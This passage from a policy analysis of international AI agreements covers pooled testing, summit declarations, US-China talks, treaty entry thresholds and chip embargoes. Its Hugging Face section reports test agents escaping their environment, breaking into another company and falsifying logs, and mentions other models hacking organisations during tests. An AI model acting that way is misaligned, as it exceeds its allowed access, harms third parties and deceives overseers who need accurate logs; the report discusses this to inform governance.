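The nuclear treaty also divided states permanently into two classes, since it recognised as nuclear-weapon states only countries that had tested a weapon before 1967. India has always called this discriminatory. If an AI treaty likewise let today's leaders keep systems that nobody else could build, India would have the same reason to stay out. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) leaves the question of how to balance global representation against the leaders' interests to future work, and the nuclear treaty is of little help in answering it.

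### Pooled testing

Governments can reduce the cost of testing by sharing institutes. If 100 countries each ran an institute the size of Canada's, they would spend about $700 million a year, more than twice the Multilateral Fund's average annual budget for 2024–26. Ten regional institutes of that size would cost about $70 million a year and need far fewer specialists.

Medicine offers an encouraging precedent. Since 2001 the World Health Organization has assessed the quality of medicines so that countries with weak regulators can buy them with some confidence. These governments still decide which medicines to allow, but they don't each need a laboratory that can test them all.

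Governments could not simply copy this for AI, because there is no agreed test that separates safe models from dangerous ones. Nine countries and the European Union launched a network of AI safety institutes in 2024, with Kenya as its only African member. The network has run several joint testing exercises, including one in ten languages, which helps countries whose languages developers neglect. But the exercises have mainly improved the institutes' methods and don't oblige any government to accept another's verdict on a model.

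Camelli and de Mooij propose that the United Nations panel and national regulators write a common testing framework, with rules on what developers must disclose. They also propose that governments create templates for recognising each other's documents. A small state would then need a few people who could read a test report critically, which is much cheaper than repeating the test. It would still have to trust the testing institutes, so governments that depend on pooled results should have a say in what the institutes test and who runs them.

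### Shared compute and benefits

Other proposals would give countries the means to use AI. The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* from UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development agency, suggests a global hub for training and technology transfer, modelled on an existing climate body. Camelli and de Mooij suggest regional centres with shared computers, supported by a voluntary fund or a system of credits. Scholefield and colleagues note the argument that leading countries might welcome some sharing because it could expand their companies' markets.

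Computers alone would not be enough. Cass-Beggs and colleagues cite 2023 figures showing that 37% of people in Africa used the internet, compared with up to 91% in Europe. A country with unreliable electricity and few trained engineers might gain more from improving its power supply and training more engineers than from a share of a distant data centre.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues also argue that governments should agree to share AI's profits before anyone has earned them, since people promise future gains more readily than money they already have. They mention the "windfall clause", under which AI companies would donate profits above a very high level, such as 1% of world output (over $1 trillion a year). Companies could sign today without paying anything immediately, so the promise is easy to obtain, but it would provide no money for inspectors in the next few years.

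Most of these plans have no results to judge yet. Camelli and de Mooij point out that the United Nations gave the Global Dialogue no new money from its regular budget, so even the meetings about fair access depend on voluntary contributions.

### What developing and middle-sized states want

The South Centre's statement to the July 2026 Dialogue calls for a Global Fund on AI, mandatory technology transfer, national control over training data, and a role for developing countries in setting safety standards and tests. It also calls for "interoperability, not uniformity" in regulation. These requests partly conflict with strict limits. Technology transfer would spread abilities that some treaty proposals are meant to contain, and countries could not easily experiment with their own rules under a single worldwide threshold. The requests fit much better with testing and reporting duties, which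 become easier to meet as a country gains expertise.

Civil society groups in developing countries want more restrictions as well as more help. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) describes a joint statement in which two networks support differentiated responsibilities and a global facility for public compute. The networks also demand a moratorium on AI systems that seriously threaten human rights, such as social scoring and autonomous weapons. Not everyone in poorer countries, then, sees regulation as an obstacle to development.

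China has presented itself as the champion of capacity building. In 2024 it promoted a General Assembly resolution that, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls on states to include AI capacity building in national policies and to cooperate more. The resolution creates no duty to pay, so recipients can't demand a particular amount of money or compute. In July 2025 China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. China also has an interest in winning customers and allies and weakening support for American export controls, which the World Internet Conference criticises for reducing countries' willingness to cooperate on safety. Chinese help could still benefit the countries that receive it, but it would not by itself make China accept limits on its own developers.

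Indian criticism is more about who makes the rules. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an opinion article in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, responds to the dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026. It accepts that the channel may prevent misunderstandings between the two countries, but objects that the channel does nothing to include other countries or to verify anything for them. It adds that India has consistently opposed using AI governance to freeze the gap in capabilities.

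India has also stayed out of the main alternatives. It did not join China's new organisation, and it did not sign the leaders' call for control of frontier models, which Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore and other middle-sized or smaller states signed. An article in The Tribune argues that India should use the rivalry between Washington and Beijing to influence what counts as an "incident" or a "capability threshold" before they settle the definitions. Both governments may want India's support because it has a large market and many engineers. A country with neither would have to bargain as part of a group, and would have more influence over a treaty that needed its ratification than over one the two powers could bring into force alone.

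## Whether minimal accords reach those who create the largest risks

If smaller states wrote an AI agreement among themselves, they would have the say they want, but it might govern very little of the most dangerous work. One way to judge this is by coverage, the share of the world's risky activity that an agreement binds in practice. It is the product of three numbers:

coverage = share of the activity that the parties host × share of that activity within the agreement's scope × expected rate of compliance

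Suppose two states host 90% of the risky activity. A treaty among twenty other states would cover at most 10% of it, even with no exemptions and perfect compliance. If the two leading states made their own agreement, exempted four-fifths of their activity, and complied 90% of the time on the rest, they would cover about 16%.

| Agreement | Hosted by parties | In scope | Compliance | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
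| Twenty other states, no exemptions | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| The two leading states, wide exemptions | 90% | 20% | 90% | 16% |
| All 22 states, wide exemptions | 100% | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| The two leading states, half the exemptions | 90% | 60% | 90% | 49% |

Once the two leading states have an agreement, bringing in the other twenty states raises coverage by less than two percentage points, while halving the exemptions raises it by more than 30. But governments tend to exempt the projects they most want to keep secret. If including those projects cut compliance to 30%, coverage would fall back to 16%.

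Coverage doesn't measure how much an agreement requires, so a duty to file a short form every year could score as high as a duty to stop training. It also treats all activity as equally dangerous. If an exempt military project produces the one system that escapes control, the agreement will have failed no matter how high its coverage was.

### Where the computing power is

The 90% is invented, but it is close to the real share. Epoch AI estimates that 82% of the AI compute produced since 2022 is in the United States and China. With that figure, the two-state agreement would cover about 15%, and a treaty among all other countries would cover 18% if they complied perfectly. But perfect compliance is unlikely, and some of that 18% is in countries that have shown little interest in a treaty.

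China's share of this is about 10%, but smuggling makes that figure uncertain. If it includes Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggled chips, using the low or high estimate instead would put the share at roughly 8% or 15%.

The figures also count chips by location rather than by who controls them. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia, and a treaty would have to specify whether China or Malaysia is responsible for what the company does with them. The location of chips may also change. President Trump said in November 2026 that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he does this, an agreement without the United States will cover even less.

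Total compute is only a rough guide to frontier development. Frontier developers use less than half of the world's AI compute, and nearly all of them are American or Chinese, so the two countries' share of the riskiest work is probably higher than 82%. Outsiders can't calculate that share exactly because there is no public register of where companies carry out their largest training runs.

### What governments promised at the summits

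Governments have held four main AI summits since 2023, and at each one they published a declaration with no legal force.

| Summit text | United States | China | What governments agreed to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Recognise the risks of frontier AI and study them together |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Work towards shared thresholds for severe risks |
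| Paris, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | Widen access to AI and make it open, ethical and sustainable |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Support voluntary projects on access, skills and trustworthy AI |

At Bletchley Park in England, 28 governments and the European Union acknowledged "substantial risks" from deliberate misuse and unintended control problems, Computer Weekly reported. The signatories hosted most of the world's frontier development, so the first number in the coverage formula was high. But the declaration did not require any laboratory to do anything differently, so it contained no duty whose coverage could be measured.

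The Seoul statement came closer to imposing a duty. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists its signatories as 27 states and the European Union. They agreed that a model could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped terrorists or other non-state groups to develop or use chemical or biological weapons. They planned to define thresholds for such risks, and suggested criteria such as a model's capabilities, safeguards and foreseeable misuses. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* noted that the statement lacked specificity.

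Sixteen companies made a separate promise in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds of their own choosing. They included OpenAI, Google, Meta and one Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, although China's government had not signed the ministers' statement.

Governments had meant to prepare proposals on thresholds for the Paris summit, but the statement they issued there set no thresholds. It mostly concerned access, market concentration and the environment. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* counted 58 signatory countries, including India, and the list that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published includes China. Britain, which had hosted the first summit, refused to sign. It cited national security and a lack of clarity about global governance, according to Tech Monitor.

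The United States and China were again both among the signatories when more than 80 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which set weaker expectations for frontier developers than the Seoul statement had. The only summit texts both countries have signed are ones that did not require their developers to change their practices. This fits the trade-off between depth and membership, in which agreements that require more tend to attract fewer members.

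### The Call for Control

The leaders who endorsed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026 wanted to go further, with mandatory testing and perhaps an international institution. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the statement with Finland's president and compared this institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). António Guterres welcomed the idea. But the leaders did not ask developers to slow down, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

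The official list of signatories from the President of the Republic of Finland does not include the United States, China, Britain or France. It has 22 names, but one is the European Commission's president and two are Finnish, so they represent 20 states. Press counts differ. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21 countries and the Commission, while *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) gives 22 countries. Accounts also disagree about France, perhaps because Emmanuel Macron pressed for stronger controls at the United Nations that week.

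The Call is therefore close to the hypothetical case of the twenty other states, except that its signatories have not accepted any duties, so its coverage is zero for now. Even if all 20 states made testing mandatory at home, the rule would miss almost every frontier laboratory unless they also applied it to foreign models sold in their markets. The European Union already regulates foreign companies in this way.

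Civil society groups criticised the Call as too timid. Matthias Spielkamp, head of AlgorithmWatch, told reporters that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on undisturbed, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wants the European Union and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against computer attacks, and to threaten executives with prison and companies with fines in the billions. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, asked every country to license AI systems, hold companies liable, and exclude those that can't meet basic safety requirements. He also wants a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

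Spielkamp is right that governments could start enforcing existing law sooner than they could bring a treaty into effect. His plan would also cover American companies well, because their own government has jurisdiction over all their work. But it needs that government's cooperation, and Trump had just told the United Nations that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The plan would also do nothing about Chinese developers. Governments can negotiate while they enforce existing law, although officials who spend time on declarations may have less for enforcement.

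### Promises by companies

Companies can make promises that their governments refuse to make. The United States did not sign the Paris Call, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the other seven companies as Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Google and Meta did not sign, and no Chinese developers are on the list. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion without committing his government.

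For a pledge like this, the first number in the formula is the share of risky activity that the signatory companies carry out. Suppose they account for 40% of the world's frontier development, the pledge applies to all of it, and they keep three-quarters of what they promise. Coverage would then be 30%, nearly double that of the two-state agreement with wide exemptions. In principle, a pledge by a few companies can cover more of the risky activity than an agreement among many states.

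Compliance is the weak point, since a company that falls behind Google or Meta could quietly drop an expensive test and no government has agreed to stop it. The Paris Call sets no shared limits on risk, and the French Center for AI Safety, one of the groups behind the red lines campaign, complained that it lacks enforcement. The companies that sign may also be those that already planned to do most of what it asks. In the week before the Call for Control, for instance, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for frontier models, and Anthropic announced a partnership on independent evaluation.

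The Paris Call could still make evasion more visible. Libnanews reports that evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and that a public directory would contain the non-sensitive results. If one developer's entries stayed empty while its rivals published theirs, customers and regulators would notice. But developers would probably have a large say in what counts as sensitive.

### What the United States and China have agreed

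In September 2026 the United States and China, the two governments that could cover most frontier AI development, agreed to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about risks and benefits and to open a channel for telling each other about incidents. The White House published these results of a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarises them. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so neither the dialogue nor the channel is limited to systems more capable than people. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

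Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would warrant a message and what it would contain. Almost two months later, the public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, because it can't pass on what it doesn't know. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably assign technical staff to the job. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate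 on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. That focus might exclude a break-in that Triolo would count, such as one where an agent copied files without damaging anything.

Before the November talks, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump announced that they would set up some "joint guardrails", but KJZZ found no details about what these would be, when the governments would negotiate them, or how they would apply. Trump had told the regional summit there that he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global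 AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The most specific result was an understanding about military decisions, which Bessent described on American television the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of it. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

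The second promise is much narrower. Suppose a general approves an air campaign and an AI system then picks 500 targets. The campaign meets the narrow promise because a person launched it, but it breaks the broad one if nobody reviews the targets. Even if an officer had only an hour to review all 500, or about seven seconds each, a government could claim to have kept the broad promise too. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council similarly warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on an AI system's recommendations unless the two countries define which decisions must stay with people.

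According to VOA, no written statement after the talks included the understanding. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) says China's official news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is consistent with Bessent's account but does not confirm it. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that, more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

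Meanwhile, both countries continued to compete. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). Such a command could keep people in charge of every attack, so it doesn't contradict the understanding, but it makes a precise text more urgent.

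Apart from the New Delhi declaration, these are the only accords on frontier risk since Bletchley that include the right parties. The other two numbers in the formula are unknown because the governments have not defined an incident or a "major" operation, and outsiders could not tell whether they had complied.

### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 shows how much can depend on an agreement's scope. OpenAI was running a safety exercise with agents that were supposed to stay inside a test environment. According to VOA, nearly 700 of them broke into Hugging Face's systems and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, dates the attack to 11 to 13 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

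A rule for released products would not have applied, because the agents were still under test. Mandatory testing before release, which the Call for Control asks for, would have required exercises like this one without making them any safer. The Strasbourg treaty also leaves most development work outside its scope. Other rules would have had a better chance of applying:

- A containment standard for tests would have applied directly, for example by forbidding a test environment with any route to the internet.
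- A duty to report incidents would have applied only after OpenAI knew what had happened. If the deadline were 72 hours from discovery, a report could have arrived as late as 23 July, ten days after the attack ended.
- Laws against computer intrusion apply whether or not a product is on sale, as Spielkamp's argument implies. But many of them require a person to have intended the break-in, which would be hard to prove about OpenAI's staff.
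- A limit on training compute would have applied before the test began, if the model was above it. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would almost certainly have prevented the company from building it.

Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests, so the attack was not isolated. If half of the dangerous activity happens before release, a rule on released products can cover at most half of it, even if every country joins and obeys.

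The new channel between Washington and Beijing might not have carried a message about the attack either. An American company's agents had broken into another American company, and the two governments have not settled whether the channel covers such cases. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government health data portals. With only a bilateral channel, the United States would have had to decide separately whether to tell Australia.

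### Military programmes and open models

Military programmes are the largest gap in most accords. The Council of Europe's convention excludes national defence, the United Nations Dialogue concerns civilian AI, and neither leading power signed the A Coruña declaration. The November understanding is the only recent commitment that concerns both countries' armed forces, and it governs decisions in war, not the development of AI systems. A military exemption can also come to cover civilian projects. If a treaty restricts only civilian training, a government can move a project into a defence contract and have the same engineers train the same model on the same chips.

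Civilian rules can still affect armed forces indirectly. Armies often adapt models built by companies, so a company that tests a model for loss of control before selling it also protects the soldiers who use it. This protection lasts only while governments prefer buying such models to training their own in secret.

Developers of open-weight models pose a different problem, because they can't recall a model after they release it. Mistral publishes the weights of some of its models, and its promise under the Paris Call to provide a means of interruption can't apply to copies already downloaded. A duty has to take effect before publication, while one developer in one country still controls the model. After that, the risky activity can take place in any country with suitable computers, and an agreement between two states would cover only their own users.

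Bessent called Chinese models dangerous and claimed that "any" AI-based attack came from them, but the attack on Hugging Face contradicts that claim. Still, if downloadable Chinese models do help criminals, American rules on closed models can't solve the problem, so the United States has its own reason to want China in an agreement.

### The case for starting with very little

Supporters of minimal accords can accept nearly all of this and still defend them. They think first-year coverage is a poor test because the main difficulty is getting the right governments to take part. If the two leading states later add one percentage point of scope, with 90% compliance, coverage rises by about 0.8 points. The same addition by the twenty other states would raise it by less than 0.1. A channel between Washington and Beijing that carries almost nothing today could therefore become more valuable than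 a strict treaty that neither has joined.

Talks also produce definitions for use in later obligations. Negotiators can't write an enforceable rule about "serious incidents" until someone decides whether the term covers an agent that copies files without damaging anything. Officials who exchange reports about real cases will probably find the hard questions sooner than lawyers who draft in the abstract. And if Triolo is right that each government needs domestic reporting first, even a weak promise between the two governments could lead to binding duties for companies at home.

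A channel can also prevent harm without restricting any activity. If an agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and shut down part of the American power grid, American officials would have to decide quickly whether China had attacked them. A warning from China before they had traced the attack would be much more convincing than a denial after they accused it, because an attacker would also deny responsibility. Technical details that helped them stop the agent would make the warning more convincing still. The coverage formula omits this benefit.

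The United States and the Soviet Union began in much the same way, setting up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of an accident that risked a nuclear explosion, and in 1988 they agreed to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles at least 24 hours in advance. Each step made the duty to communicate more definite. But the process took 25 years, and AI companies may replace several generations of models before two governments complete even the first step.

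China's record with crisis lines is less encouraging. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A crisis line helps only if both governments use it, and a government may refuse contact during a crisis to show its anger.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that relations between the two countries may not allow much more than the September summit's limited results, because China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up. He still thought talks could help each side understand the risks and build some confidence. If he is right, the strict treaty that some critics compare the dialogue with was never available. But his argument doesn't show that the dialogue will achieve anything.

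Minimal accords have a mixed record of preparing the way for later duties. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) credits the Seoul company commitments and the Call for Control with laying the groundwork for its own text, and it asks for more definite conduct than the Bletchley Declaration did. But governments set out in May 2024 to define thresholds for severe risk, and two and a half years later the Paris Call still had none. It promises a common framework for evaluation and risk management, which is partly what the Seoul signatories had hoped to build. Membership has not grown steadily either, since the two leading states have each signed some of the successive texts but not others.

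### Evidence that would confirm the defence

The United States and China could show that their talks are leading to obligations by publishing a joint definition of an incident. Rules in both countries requiring companies to report such incidents by a deadline would be stronger evidence. A written Chinese version of the November understanding would also help, particularly if it specified which military decisions require a human. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, which would be the first chance to check for these steps.

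Using the channel would be more convincing than any text. The most convincing use would be a government's early warning about an accident that embarrassed it and that the other side had not yet discovered. A government that reported only its rival's failures, or sent messages after newspapers had already published the story, would be using the channel for publicity.

If Google, Meta or a leading Chinese developer signed the Paris Call, that would be some evidence that minimal accords work. Published evaluations that made a signatory look bad would be stronger evidence, as would a delayed release that was plausibly due to the company's promise. If the accords are working, their scope should also expand from released products to tests and internal use, where the July attack took place. Another round of declarations with new signatories but the same promises would count against the case for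 minimal accords.

Some evidence of whether the channel works may never become public, because both governments would have reasons to keep quiet about a warning that stopped an accident from becoming a crisis. A lack of public examples is therefore weak evidence that the channel is useless.

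## Conditions for joining, staying out and leaving

Any treaty that commits the United States and China to limits on AI will need clauses on when it takes effect, how its members treat outsiders, and how a member can leave. These clauses can matter more than the length of the text. A detailed treaty binds nobody until it enters into force, and even a short one can pressure states that refuse to sign if its members control something those states need.

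### Entry thresholds

The simplest entry-into-force clause requires a set number of ratifications. The Council of Europe's AI convention, for example, requires five. This works fairly well for a human rights treaty, because each state's promise mainly protects people on its own territory. But it is a poor rule for a treaty limiting AI training, because 50 states without a frontier developer could bring the treaty into force while the risky work continued elsewhere.

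*Article 16* of the Montreal Protocol also set a threshold based on the regulated activity. To take effect, the treaty needed at least 11 ratifications from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals. The Kyoto Protocol needed 55 parties, including industrial countries that produced 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The Paris Agreement needed 55 parties that together produced 55% of global greenhouse gas emissions, and it met both thresholds in less than a year.

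A share requirement gives large states bargaining power. The United States produced about 36% of the emissions that counted towards Kyoto's threshold, so when it refused to ratify, 64% remained and any group with more than 9% could block the treaty. Russia had 17%. Japan and Canada had about 12% between them, and Barrett reports that both would ratify only if they received generous credit for the carbon their forests absorb. He attributes this demand to fear that industry would move to countries without emission limits, but the threshold must have strengthened their position.

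The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can't enter into force until 44 named states with nuclear reactors have all ratified it. More than 170 states have ratified it, but it is still not in force. After Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, nine of the 44 required ratifications were missing, including those of the United States, China and India. The states that have ratified can hold conferences on how to persuade the others, but they can't waive the condition. The treaty has had some effect anyway, since its organisation runs a worldwide monitoring network and only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1998.

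The longer the list of named states, the less likely it is that all of them will ratify. If each state were 95% likely to ratify and decided independently, the chance that all would ratify would be about 90% for a list of two and only about 10% for a list of 44.

### What a compute threshold would require

Epoch AI estimates that 72% of all AI compute is in the United States and 10% is in China. The distribution of frontier training is unknown, so these shares can stand in for it. This example assumes that 18 other states hold 1% each.

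| Share of compute needed | Fewest states that could meet it | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | One: the United States | The United States |
| 80% | Two: the United States and China | The United States |
| 95% | Fifteen: the United States, China and 13 others | The United States, China, or any six of the others |

A state can block the treaty alone only if its share is larger than the gap between the threshold and 100%. China therefore has no veto at 80%, because the United States and eight smaller states could reach that level without it. The threshold would have to exceed 90% to guarantee that China was bound, and at that level a few smaller states could also hold up the treaty or demand concessions.

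Negotiators would also have to agree on each country's share of chips. China's share would be roughly 8% with the low estimate of smuggled chips and 15% with the high one, so the threshold that guaranteed its membership would be 92% or 85%. If they counted chips by owner instead of location, China's share would be just over 5%, and even a 95% threshold would barely give it a veto. The Montreal Protocol used consumption in the year before its adoption, so no state could gain influence by buying more chemicals during the ratification period. An AI treaty could use a past date too, but chip sales are growing so fast that the figures might soon leave out an important new host country.

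A simpler entry-into-force clause would require ratification by the United States, China and a modest number of other states. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly required ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states, and it was in force within two years.

An entry threshold reassures a government that it won't have to show restraint alone, but other states can still benefit without joining. Barrett concludes that Kyoto's entry condition did little to change behaviour. In 1992 the European Community offered to adopt a carbon tax if other rich countries did the same, and dropped the plan when they refused.

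### How the Montreal Protocol treated outsiders

The Montreal Protocol penalised countries that stayed out by restricting trade with them. Its *Article 4*, published by UNEP, required parties to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year. It also provided for a later ban on products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and barred parties from subsidising exports of equipment for making the chemicals. UNEP's amended text shows that the parties extended the import bans to new chemicals when they added them to the treaty.

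An accounting rule also put pressure on exporters. The protocol defined a country's consumption as what it produced plus what it imported, minus what it exported. From 1993, countries could no longer subtract exports to non-parties. If a country made 100 tonnes and sold 30 to a non-party, its consumption under the treaty rose from 70 tonnes to 100. If its limit was 80, it had to cut production or get its customer to join. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains that the drafters wanted exporters to persuade non-parties to join.

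The pressure to join grew as more countries became members. Suppose a country saves $100 million a year by keeping its old chemicals and earns $400 million a year from exporting refrigerators that contain them. If members make up 10% of its export market, staying out costs it $40 million in lost sales, so it stays out. At 25% it breaks even, and at 60% it loses $240 million in sales and is much better off joining. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes a tipping point of this kind, after which the remaining countries had little choice but to join.

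By 1997 the protocol had 163 parties. A book on the trade provisions concluded that they contributed significantly to this, according to its publisher, Routledge. But it is hard to separate their effect from that of cheaper substitutes and the money that poorer countries received for joining. Barrett still considers the protocol a good model and, in January 2024, joined several co-authors in calling for narrow, binding climate agreements along the same lines.

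The protocol also let a non-party keep trading if it supplied data and a meeting of the parties found that it fully complied with the limits. The purpose was to protect the ozone layer, which a state could do just as well by meeting the limits without signing.

### Chips as leverage

Outsiders would lose suppliers under an AI treaty, rather than customers as in the ozone case. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, relies on this loss of suppliers. Besides TSMC, it cites Nvidia, which designed most AI chips in 2025, and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced processors. Two or three companies dominated the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips also need.

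Under Article VI of the draft, members could normally sell AI chips to each other but would normally refuse to sell them, or the equipment to make them, to anyone else. Even ordinary advanced chips, such as those in phones and laptops, could go to outsiders only if the treaty's technical body authorised it. Joining would benefit a state by letting it buy chips and run them under supervision.

The leverage this gives depends on which countries stay outside. A country such as India, which imports nearly all its AI chips, would find it very hard to build a frontier industry without them. China is less vulnerable. It has a growing supply chain of its own, and the United States already restricts its purchases, so the threat of an embargo adds little. An offer to lift the restrictions might attract it more. But the draft allows members to transfer chip-making equipment to each other only if the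 whole Executive Council agrees, so the United States could keep refusing China the machines it most wants.

The embargo would be weakest against the United States, because American companies design most of the chips and the main foreign suppliers are in places that depend on American protection. Chip controls could therefore help the United States and China bring other countries into the agreement, but would give those countries little power over the United States.

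The effect on outsiders would also be slow. They would keep the chips they already had, which last a few years, and could try to smuggle in more. They could still rent chips in member countries, though under monitoring. MIRI suggests that members could ban such rentals, or even access to AI models over the internet, if the milder measures failed. That would put more pressure on governments to join, but it would also harm hospitals and businesses that had no say in whether to join.

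Taiwan makes most of the chips but can't easily join a treaty alongside China. If members treated it as an ordinary non-party, the Netherlands would normally have to refuse it lithography machines, which would reduce the supply of chips for everyone. MIRI points out that Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, and proposes something similar for AI. An exception for non-parties that comply, like the one in the Montreal Protocol, would achieve the same result.

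Members also have to be willing to carry out the threat. Barrett gives an example from the World Trade Organization (WTO), which ruled against American steel tariffs in 2003. The European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus, and the United States lifted its own tariffs before they took effect. The Union could easily replace Florida's oranges, whereas a chip embargo would cost suppliers billions in sales, so each would be tempted to let others enforce it. The embargo would also discriminate between WTO members, and governments would probably have to defend it under the trade rules' national security exception.

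### The claimed right to act against facilities

MIRI's draft goes well beyond trade. Article I says that only members may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. Article XII lets members sabotage or bomb a facility even in a state that never joined. Except in an emergency, a member should first try measures such as sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.

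Under the draft, a member that uses force must have credible evidence, use no more force than necessary, and limit harm to civilians. It must explain publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop. It may not annex territory or try to overthrow the government. The draft bases these provisions on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, on the grounds that superintelligence would threaten every state and might develop too fast for states to respond afterwards.

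The legal objection to such strikes is strong. Article 51 of the UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers extend this to an attack that is about to happen, but it is much harder to extend it to a data centre that might produce a dangerous system in a year or two. The members' promise not to treat such strikes as aggression wouldn't bind the state under attack, which would keep its right to self-defence. The Charter also overrides other treaties where they conflict with it. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, claiming self-defence, the Security Council condemned the attack unanimously.

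The draft's definitions make mistakes more likely. It presumes that unauthorised training above the limits aims at superintelligence. This is useful among members, who have accepted those limits, but a non-member could become a target for training a model that companies now build routinely. The non-member might also have nuclear weapons, as Russia, India and Pakistan do. A government that expected an attack would have good reason to hide its computers or move them underground, which would leave everyone with worse evidence.

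The authors reply that governments will use force against a threat this serious whether or not a treaty mentions it. They cite the cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010 and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. They also expect written rules to make misuse of force less likely, and MIRI adds that the agreement aims to avert military conflict by giving states other ways to resolve their fears. The precedents show that states use force in this way, but they don't make it lawful. If members would attack anyway, a rule that requires evidence and a public explanation is probably better than no rule. But some governments that would accept the training limits might refuse to endorse bombing, and the treaty could lose more members over Article XII than it gained through deterrence.

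### How existing treaties end

A government that accepts limits on AI will also want to know when they will end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines this question for a cap on training compute that NATO's members and China have signed. It surveys treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and ozone, and finds that none sets out criteria for deciding that its purpose has been achieved. Their clauses on ending mostly deal with a state that wants to leave early.

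The table gives the terms of some of these treaties. (Finke lists six months' notice for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its text requires three.)

| Treaty | Planned duration | Notice for leaving | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | About 14 years at least | Two years, no reason needed | Japan gave notice and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, then extended indefinitely | Three months, after extraordinary events | North Korea left in 2003, but many states don't recognise its exit |
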